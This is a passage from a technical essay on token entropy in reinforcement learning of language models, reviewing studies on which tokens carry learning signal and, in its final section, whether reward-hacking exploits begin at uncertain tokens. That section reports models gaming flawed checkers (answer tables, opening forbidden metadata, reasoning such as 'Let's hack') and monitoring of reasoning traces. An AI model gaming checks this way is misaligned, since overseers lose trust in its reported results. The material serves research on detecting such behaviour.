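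The experiment doesn't show where the gradient acted during training. Because all positions share parameters, one position may differ after training because of updates elsewhere, and another may be unchanged because its many updates canceled out. The set of high-divergence positions also changes during training. When the Qwen team followed a 7B model through DAPO training, this set came to resemble the final one only slowly, with a sharp rise in similarity near the end. The swaps therefore don't establish whether training on the high-divergence positions alone would have produced the same model.

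### Training on the positions that change

*Sparse but Critical* includes a small experiment on that question. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and multiplied each token's advantage by a weight based on how much the token's probability had changed since the previous version of the model. One variant was meant to emphasize tokens whose probability was changing a lot, and the other those whose probability was changing little. Over three runs each, ordinary DAPO averaged 42.5% on three math benchmarks, the first variant 45.1% and the second 44.9%.

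Both variants give a weight of exactly 1 to a token that hasn't changed. The first raises the weight of changing tokens above 1, and the second lowers it below 1. If changing tokens carried most of the useful signal, lowering their weight should have hurt. Instead, it helped about as much as raising it, so the gain probably has another cause, such as more stable training.

In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the entropy mask with one based on divergence. Their method doesn't need a finished model for comparison. It averages the next-token distributions at each token position across all rollouts for a prompt, measures how far each rollout's distribution is from this average, and updates only the 10% of tokens that deviate most. About half of the selected tokens had high entropy and half had low. The team trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with five random seeds and averaged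 accuracy over seven benchmarks, counting both single attempts and the best of four.

| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | GRPO, all tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Top 10% by divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10.07 | 14.75 | 12.32 | 16.35 |
| 1.5B | 24.11 | 25.05 | 24.84 | 29.23 |
| 7B | 46.52 | 46.28 | 45.41 | 50.68 |

The entropy mask did worse than ordinary GRPO at every size, which fits the earlier pattern that it helps small models little. But the table is weak evidence that divergence finds decisions. The 300th token of one response usually has nothing to do with the 300th token of another, so a position can deviate from the average just because the responses are at different points in the argument. The baseline was also poor, since GRPO left the 7B model slightly worse than before training. And when Feng and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only on the 90% of tokens their method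 leaves out, it scored 60.6% on single attempts at grade-school problems, against 57.5% for GRPO. On the best of four attempts it scored 85.1%, against 85.3% for the selected 10%. If training on either set of tokens beats training on all of them, the choice of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

### Uncertain wording, settled answers

The tokens that entropy selects are more direct evidence against it as a marker of decisions. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) studied a task in which a model decides whether two numbers in a financial document refer to the same fact. At some positions the model was uncertain between "company" and "company's", which gives high entropy but doesn't affect the decision. At others it was choosing between "2024" and "2023", or between "different" and "consistent", and the answer depended on the choice.

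To separate these cases, their method takes the positions with the highest entropy, substitutes the most likely alternatives, and samples several continuations from each. It keeps a position only if, for at least one substitute, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a threshold. Because it starts from uncertain positions, the method can discard those that aren't decisions but can't find decisions the model makes confidently. It also lacks a control that keeps the original token, which matters early in a response, when continuations may disagree whichever token comes next. Even so, in a model trained only with RLVR, the tokens that passed the test included many words like "but", "if" and "because", the kind that Wang and colleagues had identified by entropy alone.

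Many high-entropy tokens don't seem to mark decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens used to plan the solution and compared them with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in the high-entropy group, but they made up less than 10% of it. Most of the rest reflected variation in phrasing. However, the paper classified tokens by their apparent function, and the swapping experiments suggest that phrasing sometimes matters too.

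Entropy can also miss important shifts in reasoning. *ARES* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, notes that words such as "but" and "however" may have very low entropy even when they mark such a shift. This is compatible with the high average entropy that Wang and colleagues found for these words, because a high average can include individual occurrences with low entropy. *ARES* detected important tokens more accurately by averaging entropy over a short window than by using single tokens, but windows of 16 to 32 tokens blurred the signal.

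Another problem is that high-entropy tokens can cluster together, which matters when a method can choose only a few positions. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), the four highest-entropy tokens in an example response all fell within one narrow stretch of text. Choosing branching points by the entropy of whole sentences gave a substantially higher pass rate. Spacing out the high-entropy tokens didn't close the gap, so clustering was only part of the problem. These two studies still rely on uncertainty, but they measure it over a phrase or sentence, where the choice between two wordings of the same thought has less influence.

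### Forking where the predicted answer changes

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures uncertainty about the answer instead of the wording. The goal is to improve tree-structured training, which samples new continuations from an intermediate point of a finished rollout. If these succeed more or less often than the original, the difference shows how much the step after the fork mattered. Forking where the answer is already settled wastes computation, because every continuation ends the same way.

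The method, belief-shift branching, considers up to 16 line breaks in each response. At each one, the software temporarily appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions at consecutive line breaks and places the fork just before the step with the largest change. A small divergence rules out a large change in the probability of the correct answer's first token, which supports the choice of measure. If the divergence between two predictions is d, that probability can't have changed by more than √(2d). This bound applies to an answer forced on the spot, which may differ from the one the model would reach with more reasoning.

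Entropy can select steps that make little difference to whether the model succeeds. In one example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved an AIME 2025 geometry problem in a response with 128 line breaks. The team estimated the chance of success at each line break from 16 continuations, then used entropy and the answer probe to choose ten forks each. Six of entropy's ten were in the last quarter of the response, where all 16 continuations succeeded both before and after the chosen step. All ten of the probe's were in the first 26%, where the model was setting up and repairing its calculation. The changes in estimated success across the chosen steps added up to 1.56 for the probe and 0.44 for entropy.

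That ratio exaggerates the difference, because an estimate from 16 continuations is noisy. If the true chance had stayed at 80% throughout the early part, neighboring estimates would still have differed by about 0.11 on average, for a total of about 1.1 over ten forks. The six wasted forks are more convincing, because there was no sign that the answer was still uncertain at those points.

A broader test on four models found smaller differences. It measured how well the full curve of success chances could be reconstructed from ten chosen positions. On AIME problems, the answer probe closed 7.5% of the gap between random placement and the best possible placement, and entropy closed 5.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 8.9% and 5.6%. The probe did better for every model on both sets, sometimes only slightly, but neither method came close to finding the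 real turning points.

The training results are more favorable. The team compared four ways of choosing where to fork: at the midpoint, by uncertainty, with the answer probe, and with a variant that uses the model's internal layers to measure how strongly it is committed to its eventual answer. Each figure is the average accuracy at a run's best checkpoint.

| Model and task | Midpoint | Uncertainty | Answer probe | Internal reading |
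|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, math | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron-9B, math | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

In four of the six comparisons, forking by uncertainty did worse than cutting the response in the middle. The answer probe beat uncertainty in five and tied in one. The gains were large for OLMo and for Nemotron on math, and negligible for Qwen. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* attributes the Qwen result to a lack of variety. After training, 63% of new continuations reached the same answer as the original, so even a well-placed fork produced little to compare.

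However, the uncertainty method averaged surprisal (the negative log probability of the token the model wrote) over each segment between line breaks, so this was not quite a test of token entropy. Surprisal equals entropy on average, but averaging over a long segment can obscure a single very uncertain token. Each method was also run only once, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

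### Early and late positions

The probe favored the first quarter of the geometry solution, so position may matter more than either measure. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compared early and late branching in a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. On MMLU, a majority vote over the branches was more accurate when they split early. Position could explain this, because a late branch inherits most of the reasoning and any mistake in it. But entropy also falls over the course of a response, and Yang describes the early region as high-entropy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of entropy.

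The comparison between base and trained models supports the same conclusion. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, lower in the middle, and slightly higher again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Just the first few swaps had a measurable effect on accuracy, but the swaps always began at the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same number of later swaps would have had less effect. In the GPT-3.5 study, the location of abrupt changes depended on the task, and on grade-school math most were in the middle of the response. Early positions are a sensible default for branching, but some decisions come later.

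### Why a poor marker may be good enough

Supporters of entropy can also cite a swapping experiment. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models that always wrote their most likely token. The two models in a pair preferred different tokens at 1% to 4% of positions, and the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher at those positions than elsewhere. Some of this gap is expected, because it takes a smaller change to reverse a near-tie than a confident preference.

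They then inserted the trained model's preferred token at every position where the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because the resulting text is the same as the trained model's own. In a second, more informative test, the trained model chose the token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, and the base model chose everywhere else, even where the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another, and greatly improved on the base model for the other two, while affecting between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. Entropy alone was therefore enough to locate most of the important changes in these models.

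Akgül and colleagues also built a training method on this result. It collects a few hundred rollouts from the base model, then raises the probability of tokens from correct rollouts and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones, but only at high-entropy positions. They report that it matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on math with roughly a thousandth of the compute.

These findings can probably be reconciled with the Qwen team's. None of the four pairs used DAPO, and three started from Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen team also found that SimpleRL, which used GRPO, mostly changed uncertain positions. Entropy seems to be a good guide to which positions change when the limits on training are tight, and a worse one when looser limits allow training to overturn confident predictions.

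The other argument for entropy is that the model computes it anyway, whereas the resampling analysis of GPT-3.5 used about a million tokens per response. Lin and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find critical tokens on grade-school problems to as little as 0.002% of full resampling, but they had to train two additional models, one on correct solutions and one on wrong ones. Comparing a base model with its trained version requires the training run that the marker is supposed to guide. The answer probe is the strongest alternative, since it adds only about 1% to the computation of a training step on math and less than 5% on code, but it needs an answer that the model can begin to state on demand.

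How accurate a marker must be depends on its use. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 tokens in a response are decision points and all of them are among the 2,000 with the highest entropy. A method that picks ten forks at random from those 2,000 will hit one decision point on average and waste the other nine. A training mask that keeps all 2,000 includes every decision point and drops 8,000 irrelevant tokens. The other 1,800 tokens it keeps add some noise, but updates to interchangeable words largely cancel over many rollouts. This may be why forking by uncertainty did so poorly in tree-structured training while the 20% mask did at least comparably well in most tests on text. The harmful errors for a mask are the tokens it wrongly leaves out, such as the confident predictions that DAPO overturned.

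## How much learning signal confident tokens carry

Leaving a confident token out of an update is harmless only if the token would have contributed little to it. Most confident tokens contribute close to nothing. But occasionally the model samples a very unlikely token at a position where it is confident, and the gradient there is about as large as it can be.

### The gradient at a confident position

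Let zⱼ be the logit of the j-th token and pⱼ its probability. If the model draws token a, the log-probability of that token is

ln pₐ = zₐ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

∂ ln pₐ / ∂zⱼ = 1[j = a] − pⱼ

With a positive advantage, the update pushes the drawn token's logit up in proportion to 1 − pₐ and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. A negative advantage reverses the directions. Squaring these pushes and adding them over the vocabulary gives the squared size of the gradient:

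1 − 2pₐ + Σⱼ pⱼ²

The model draws each token a with probability pₐ, so the average of pₐ over many draws is Σⱼ pⱼ². The average squared size is therefore 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ².

If a single draw moves the logits a small step along the gradient, the drawn token's log-probability changes by the step size times the advantage times this squared size.

| Choice between two tokens | Token drawn | How often | Squared size |
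|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Either | Always | 0.5 |
| 99/1 | The 99% token | 99 times in 100 | 0.0002 |
| 99/1 | The 1% token | Once in 100 | 1.96 |
| 99/1 | Average over draws | – | 0.02 |

The average learning signal at a position is 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the probability of token j. A position split 99/1 between two tokens therefore carries about 1/25 as much signal on average as one split evenly, and 99% of that signal comes from the 1 in 100 draws that produce the unlikely token. He et al. use the same average to explain why updates at uncertain positions tend to have more effect.

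The entropy measurements on Qwen3-8B allow a rough estimate for a whole response. Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens and every position offers just two options. The 5,000 positions with an entropy below 0.01 nats would contribute a total squared size of at most 13, and the 2,000 positions above 0.672 nats would contribute at least about 960. Nearly all of the 13 would come from six or seven surprising tokens.

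This estimate has two weaknesses. First, squaring gradient sizes understates the combined effect of small gradients that point in the same direction. The gradient for the 99% token is 50 times shorter than the gradient at an even split, but its square is 2,500 times smaller. Because all positions share the model's parameters, thousands of these small gradients can add up. That might be why training on confident tokens alone helped early on in He and colleagues' experiments. Second, a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large change, because clipping restricts unlikely tokens the most.

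### What the outcome says about a confident choice

The size of the gradient measures how far one sample moves a token's probability, but not whether that probability should move. He and colleagues define the ideal update from all the rollouts that pass through a given position and end in success. It would move the model's probability for each token toward the share of those rollouts that have the token at that position.

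He and colleagues measure the gap between the two distributions by the KL divergence and average it over successes and failures. That average equals the mutual information between the token and the reward, which cannot exceed the token's entropy, so the entropy also limits how far the model should shift at that position on average. They call this limit a capacity. It limits only the size of the shift, and the sign of the advantage determines the direction.

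The limit applies to the average, and individual tokens can deserve far more credit than the limit suggests. Suppose a model chooses "expand" with 99% probability and "substitute" with 1%, and its chance of solving the problem is 6% after "expand" and 80% after "substitute". About 12% of successful rollouts then contain "substitute", twelve times its usual share, compared with 0.2% of failures. Averaged over both outcomes, the shift is only 0.017 nats, well below the ceiling of 0.056. A position can therefore look unimportant on average even when its best option is a rare token.

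A mask based only on entropy discards the update at this position whichever token the model samples. This hardly matters for the 99% token, but it also discards the learning signal from the occasional "substitute". If the rare token instead begins an exploit, the mask removes the direct update that would reinforce it.

Some alternatives to a confident token are so unlikely that training almost never samples them. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examines the first word of a response, where the model is usually extremely confident. Starting with a different word led to distinct solutions that were about as likely to be correct, but ordinary sampling almost never produced them. Training made the model even more confident in its usual opening.

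He and colleagues' own training method gives confident tokens slightly less weight but still learns from them. It increases the size of the advantage for tokens with above-average entropy and reduces it for the rest, by at most 10% in the settings they used, so every confident token keeps at least 90% of its original weight in the update. But they warn against training on confident tokens alone. When they trained a model only on confident tokens from successful rollouts, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was 12% below that of the model trained on uncertain tokens. With 256 attempts, it did worse than the model before training.

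### How an update changes entropy

Confident tokens also influence learning indirectly, because updates to them make the model more or less certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explained this effect with a first-order approximation, which assumes that each update is small. The derivative of the entropy H at a position with respect to one logit is

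∂H / ∂zⱼ = −pⱼ (ln pⱼ + H)

Raising the logit of a token that is more likely than average in this sense (−ln pⱼ below H) lowers the entropy, and raising the logit of a less likely token increases it. Adding up the effects of small changes Δzⱼ across the vocabulary gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln p , Δz )

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones.

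To connect this to rewards, *CE-GPPO* (2025) substitutes the change that a plain policy gradient would make on average, which is the step size η times the token's probability times its advantage:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln p , p × A )

At the 99/1 position, reinforcing the likely token lowers the entropy by 0.0009 for each unit of step size and advantage. Reinforcing the unlikely token raises it by 0.09, which is 99 times as much. But the model draws the likely token 99 times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly if both tokens have the same advantage. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *STARE* that this cancellation holds for any distribution. Their method gives surprising tokens in successful rollouts more weight whenever entropy drops below a target. They report that it improves AIME accuracy by 4% to 8% over DAPO.

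Entropy collapse therefore requires likely tokens to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. This is usual in RLVR because a competent model's most probable reasoning is more often correct. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which fits the steady decline in entropy they observed.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the covariance formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, and its median error for the size of the change was 12.7%. The researchers used the observed logit changes, so they confirmed that the approximation is accurate, but not that advantages explain those changes.

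The version with advantages can fail. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. These rewards don't depend on the tokens, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. But entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The formula leaves out clipping and second-order effects, which matter more when the main term is zero. For a choice between two tokens without clipping, Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards lower the entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability below 82.4% and raise it above that, so even updates that contain no information can spread out the model's confident predictions.

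### Training on other selections of tokens

Two studies from 2026 tested alternatives to selecting tokens by entropy alone. If entropy identified all the useful tokens, other selection methods should do worse, and combining entropy with further information shouldn't help.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted tokens by attention entropy. When a model computes its next token, it gives each earlier position an attention weight, which controls how much that position contributes. Attention entropy measures how evenly the model spreads these weights, scaled so that long contexts don't automatically score higher. It correlated only weakly with token entropy (−0.19 across 97,995 tokens), so a model can be nearly certain of a token and still draw on many parts of the text.

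The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, using either all tokens or a subset. The attention-based subsets contained the 20% of tokens in each response with either the most concentrated or the most diffuse attention.

| Tokens used in training | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 |
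| High token entropy only | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 |
| Concentrated attention only | 5.60 | 30.47 | 24.39 | 66.43 | 31.72 |
| Diffuse attention only | 4.62 | 20.18 | 16.82 | 46.79 | 22.10 |
| All, reweighted by attention entropy | 7.37 | 36.95 | 31.41 | 73.88 | 37.40 |

Training on the subset of tokens with concentrated attention was stable but leveled off early. Training on the subset with diffuse attention broke down in five of eight runs, with responses that became very short, unstable in length or incoherent. The three surviving runs reached 12.31% on AIME, more than twice the score of full training. Li and colleagues selected these runs by their outcome, so the result shows that such tokens can contain a useful signal, but not that the signal is reliable.

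The best results came from keeping every token. In the last row of the table, training gave more weight to concentrated attention at first and gradually shifted that weight toward diffuse attention. Li and colleagues tried this with attention from three layers of the model, and all three versions averaged more than 37%.

Selecting tokens by high entropy alone matched full training on average but did worse on AIME, the benchmark where Wang and colleagues reported their largest gains. However, all the AIME scores in this experiment were low. Full training reached 5.83%, compared with 33.3% on AIME'24 for Wang and colleagues' 8B model, so the two experiments tested models of very different ability.

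The random subset came within 0.7 points of full training, whereas a random fifth lost 3.6 points on AIME'24 in Jin and colleagues' replication. When random selection works as well as it did in the first case, a good score for a small subset is weak evidence that its tokens are special. The random subset's score doesn't show that confident tokens are useful either, because a random fifth of all tokens includes about a fifth of the uncertain ones, which could supply most of the signal.

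Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, considered the drawn token as well as the position. Their relative surprisal index (RSI) is

RSI = 1 + ln pₐ / H

The index compares the drawn token's surprise, −ln pₐ, with the entropy, which is the average surprise at that position. At an even split between two tokens, either one scores 0. At a 99/1 split, the likely token scores 0.82 and the unlikely one −81. Training keeps only tokens whose index is between −6 and an upper limit of 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on model size.

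This range removes different tokens than an entropy mask does. If a position has only two options, the upper limit of 0.8 drops a likely token only when its probability exceeds about 98%, and the limit of 0.9 only above about 99.98%. Many confident tokens therefore remain in the update, especially in the smaller models. The lower limit drops unlikely tokens with a probability below about 10%, which have the largest gradients.

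| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO, all tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Less weight on unlikely tokens | RSI range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 11.83 | 14.25 |
| 3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 18.32 | 21.83 |
| 7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 28.87 | 31.24 |

These are average accuracies on AIME and AMC, an easier competition. The RSI range did best at every size, but these results use the best of three upper limits that Lv and colleagues tried for each model. With the other limits, the gains over GRPO were between 0.08 and 1.06 points. The team also generally used one random seed, so a gain of two or three points could be partly luck.

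In their ablations on the 3B model, dropping only predictable tokens left accuracy unchanged (18.45%), dropping only extreme surprises raised it slightly (19.14%), and dropping both raised it to 21.83%. One possible reason that dropping both helped more is that the loss averages over the remaining tokens, so removing only predictable ones gives more weight to the rest, including surprises whose gradients are already large.

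Lv and colleagues also tried fixed limits on the sampled token's probability. Training only on tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90% lowered accuracy at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.9 points, and at 3B and 7B, narrower ranges usually did at least as much harm. This is evidence that training can't safely ignore both confident choices and unlikely ones, but the limits exclude the two together, so the experiment doesn't show which exclusion lowered accuracy.

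STARE gives surprising tokens in successful rollouts more weight, while the RSI range removes the most extreme ones, and both report gains. The gradient calculation suggests that both can help because surprising tokens are the most informative tokens at confident positions and also the noisiest. An unlikely token in a successful rollout gets a large update whether it caused the success, like "substitute" in the example, or appeared by chance. Over many rollouts the accidental updates cancel, but a token that appears once in a hundred draws has few updates to average over.

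Other methods treat confident tokens differently depending on the outcome. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) strengthens the reward for uncertain choices in successful rollouts and the penalty for confident choices in failed ones. In *HTPO* (2026), Yao, Li and colleagues sort tokens into eight groups by problem difficulty, answer correctness and entropy, and give each group its own training objective. They report gains over DAPO of 8.6 points on AIME'24 and 6.7 on AIME'25.

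The claim that uncertain tokens carry most of the average signal is well supported. It follows from the softmax gradient, and it fits the poor results Wang and colleagues got from training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. But confident tokens carry some signal too. They occasionally include unlikely samples with very large gradients, and the best results in both of these studies came from methods that kept many confident tokens in the update.

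### Whether higher entropy is what helps

Wang and colleagues suggested that their mask works by keeping entropy high, and Cui and colleagues make the strongest case for the underlying idea. In runs without measures to maintain entropy, they found that accuracy R followed the average entropy H according to

R = −a eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and when entropy reaches zero it can go no higher than b − a. On this view, a model spends its entropy to gain accuracy, and training stalls when none is left.

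Two proposed remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method, reports average accuracy over seven math benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO scored 45.8%, clip-higher 47.2%, Clip-Cov 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2%. For the 7B model, the scores in the same order were 38.6%, 38.8%, 40.4% and 40.6%. When entropy leveled off in the GRPO run, it was more than ten times higher with KL-Cov.

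These gains show that the methods help, but not that they help by raising entropy, because the methods also change which tokens the model learns from. The fitted curve is even weaker evidence. Entropy falls and accuracy rises during most training runs, so a smooth curve will often connect them even if neither causes the other.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* isolated the effect of entropy by controlling it directly, with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed that of a run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then leveled off. So a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy, and on this test preserving entropy helped. But the correlation between entropy and average accuracy across training varied with the task, from 0.42 on AIME 2024 to 0.05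 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

In the coin-flip experiments, where rewards were random and carried no information about which answers were correct, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could improve whether entropy was rising or falling. In one unclipped run, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. Falling entropy didn't guarantee progress either. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models made early gains. Chen and colleagues suggest that concentrating probability helps a model that already favors correct answers but entrenches the errors of one that doesn't.

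A model's entropy before reinforcement learning may also matter. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied it by changing pre-training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They treated the standard training loss as a reward for the correct next token, equal to one divided by that token's probability, and then made this reward larger or smaller. If the correct token has a probability of 50%, the standard reward is 2. One setting raised it to 2.28 to make the model more precise, and another lowered it to 1.63 to make the model more diverse.

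Both settings gave similar predictive accuracy on text, but the precise models had lower entropy. After reinforcement learning on math, the precise versions of a 4-billion and a 10-billion-parameter model beat the diverse versions on average accuracy, majority vote and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The diverse versions started with higher entropy but lost it early in reinforcement learning, and their responses became much shorter.

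Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing only tokens outside the model's 100 most likely choices, which allowed variety among the plausible ones. This gave the best results on the 10-billion-parameter model and prevented entropy collapse. The result suggests that uncertainty helps when it is spread over reasonable options, and that the probability a model gives to thousands of poor ones mostly causes errors. Wang and colleagues' two-temperature experiment also supports this.

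Yu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms. Entropy didn't predict which algorithm would be most accurate. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and had the best average accuracy. At 7B, however, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. They ran each combination only once, and some of the benchmarks are small, so the exact ranking means little. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, also describes one group of runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy zigzagged, and others in which models learned productively at low entropy.

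Part of the explanation is that average entropy mixes successful and failed responses. Yu and colleagues compared both kinds on the same questions and found that failed responses had higher token entropy for all 12 combinations of model and algorithm, with a statistically clear difference in 10. An algorithm can keep entropy high by preserving uncertainty in failed responses. The same pattern may explain why Zhao and colleagues' mask did badly when it ranked tokens across a whole batch.

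Low entropy did hurt performance when the models had many attempts. One of the six algorithms drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. The 3B and 7B models trained with it still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. But with 64 attempts per problem, they solved only 85.6% and 89.6% of the problems, down from 92.8% and 94.8% before any reinforcement learning.

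## Whether exploits begin at uncertain points in the reasoning

When a mask keeps only high-entropy tokens, training directly reinforces the start of an exploit only if the exploit begins at one of those tokens. No published work appears to measure token entropy at the point where a model turns to an exploit, so the evidence is indirect.

### What counts as the beginning

A response can fork in its wording, its strategy, or its code and actions. The choice between "company" and "company's" that Pang and colleagues describe is a fork in wording, and either option leads to the same outcome. A fork in strategy is a choice between ways of earning the reward, such as working out how to find primes or listing the tests' expected answers. A fork in code or action is the token that commits the response to something the check wrongly accepts, such as the first entry in a table of answers or a command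 that opens a forbidden file.

A fork in strategy and a fork in the code need not have the same entropy. A model may be uncertain whether to write a real prime-number function or a table of answers, then write the table with near certainty once it has chosen it, so that only the fork in strategy has high entropy. An exploit can also begin in the code with no fork in strategy, when a model that never considered cheating reaches an uncertain point and chooses a shortcut that passes only because there are too few tests.

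### Exploits as visible choices

In the simplest account, the model considers the exploit in writing and then picks it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their reward, their reasoning often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second language model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during coding tasks. The second model could detect reward hacking far more effectively this way than by monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

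*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes traces that look even more like a fork in strategy, in which models acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate options, and then break the rules. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in the same trajectory, which is unlikely to be chance. If exploits usually start this way, they probably start at high-entropy tokens, because words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "suppose" and "however", had some of the highest average entropies in Wang and colleagues' measurements.

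In Thaman's benchmark, models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, but a rationale doesn't always present a choice between honesty and cheating. One model opened a metadata folder because this would be "much more efficient" than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. Thaman suggests that many models treat exploits as legitimate ways to solve the problem. The fork in such a trace is between a fast method and a slow one, and its wording doesn't distinguish it from the forks in honest work.

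A stated reason also doesn't show when the model chose the exploit. A monitor succeeds if it finds the exploit mentioned anywhere in the trace. The sentence it finds may be where the model made the choice, or it may explain a choice that was already nearly certain several paragraphs earlier.

### Accidents that become deliberate

EleutherAI's 2026 study of early signs of reward hacking suggests that the first exploits may not involve a choice of strategy. The group generated about 1,200 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker identified the solutions that passed only because of the flaw. Every problem contained a hint about the flaw, often a note on how the evaluation worked or a debugging log. EleutherAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 14 of the types and tested it on 10 others, after discarding two types because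 their problems were poor.

The aim was to estimate how likely an exploit was before it became common enough to observe. EleutherAI made a donor model by training a copy of gpt-oss-20b on exploits with the reasoning left out. When the donor then solved problems with reasoning, about 34% of its attempts were successful exploits, and the reasoning usually showed an intention to exploit the checker. The group used the opening words of these traces as prefixes, let the main model continue from them, and averaged

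E × p(y) / q(y)

Here E is 1 if the continuation is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the main model would write prefix y, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would. The ratio p(y)/q(y) corrects for having forced the prefix. A prefix that always leads to an exploit adds only one in a million to the average if the main model is a million times less likely than the donor to write it.

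Before the main model had learned much, five-word prefixes from the donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main model was also more likely to have written the donor's prefixes itself. The trend in the estimates perfectly separated six cases in which exploits became common from ten in which they didn't, but eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart from the six.

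The estimates were far too low early in training. At checkpoint 15 the model exploited the checker in 0.45% of ordinary attempts, about 90,000 times the estimated rate. At checkpoint 44 the estimate was 1.2% and the true rate was 6.6%. To find out why, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind exploits produced without a prefix for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Exploits searched | Share with no exploit-related word | Median position of the first such word |
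|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30% | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

Most early exploit traces contained no exploit-related words. The prefixes began with deliberate reasoning about the exploit, so they did not capture how the model was reaching it. EleutherAI concludes that early exploits looked "accidental" and began to look "deliberate" only later. Even at checkpoint 44, the first exploit-related word typically appeared two-fifths of the way through the trace.

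The table's results come from supervised fine-tuning, so they are limited evidence about RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model toward exploits that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning the model has to find exploits itself, so accidental and deliberate ones might appear in a different order or proportion.

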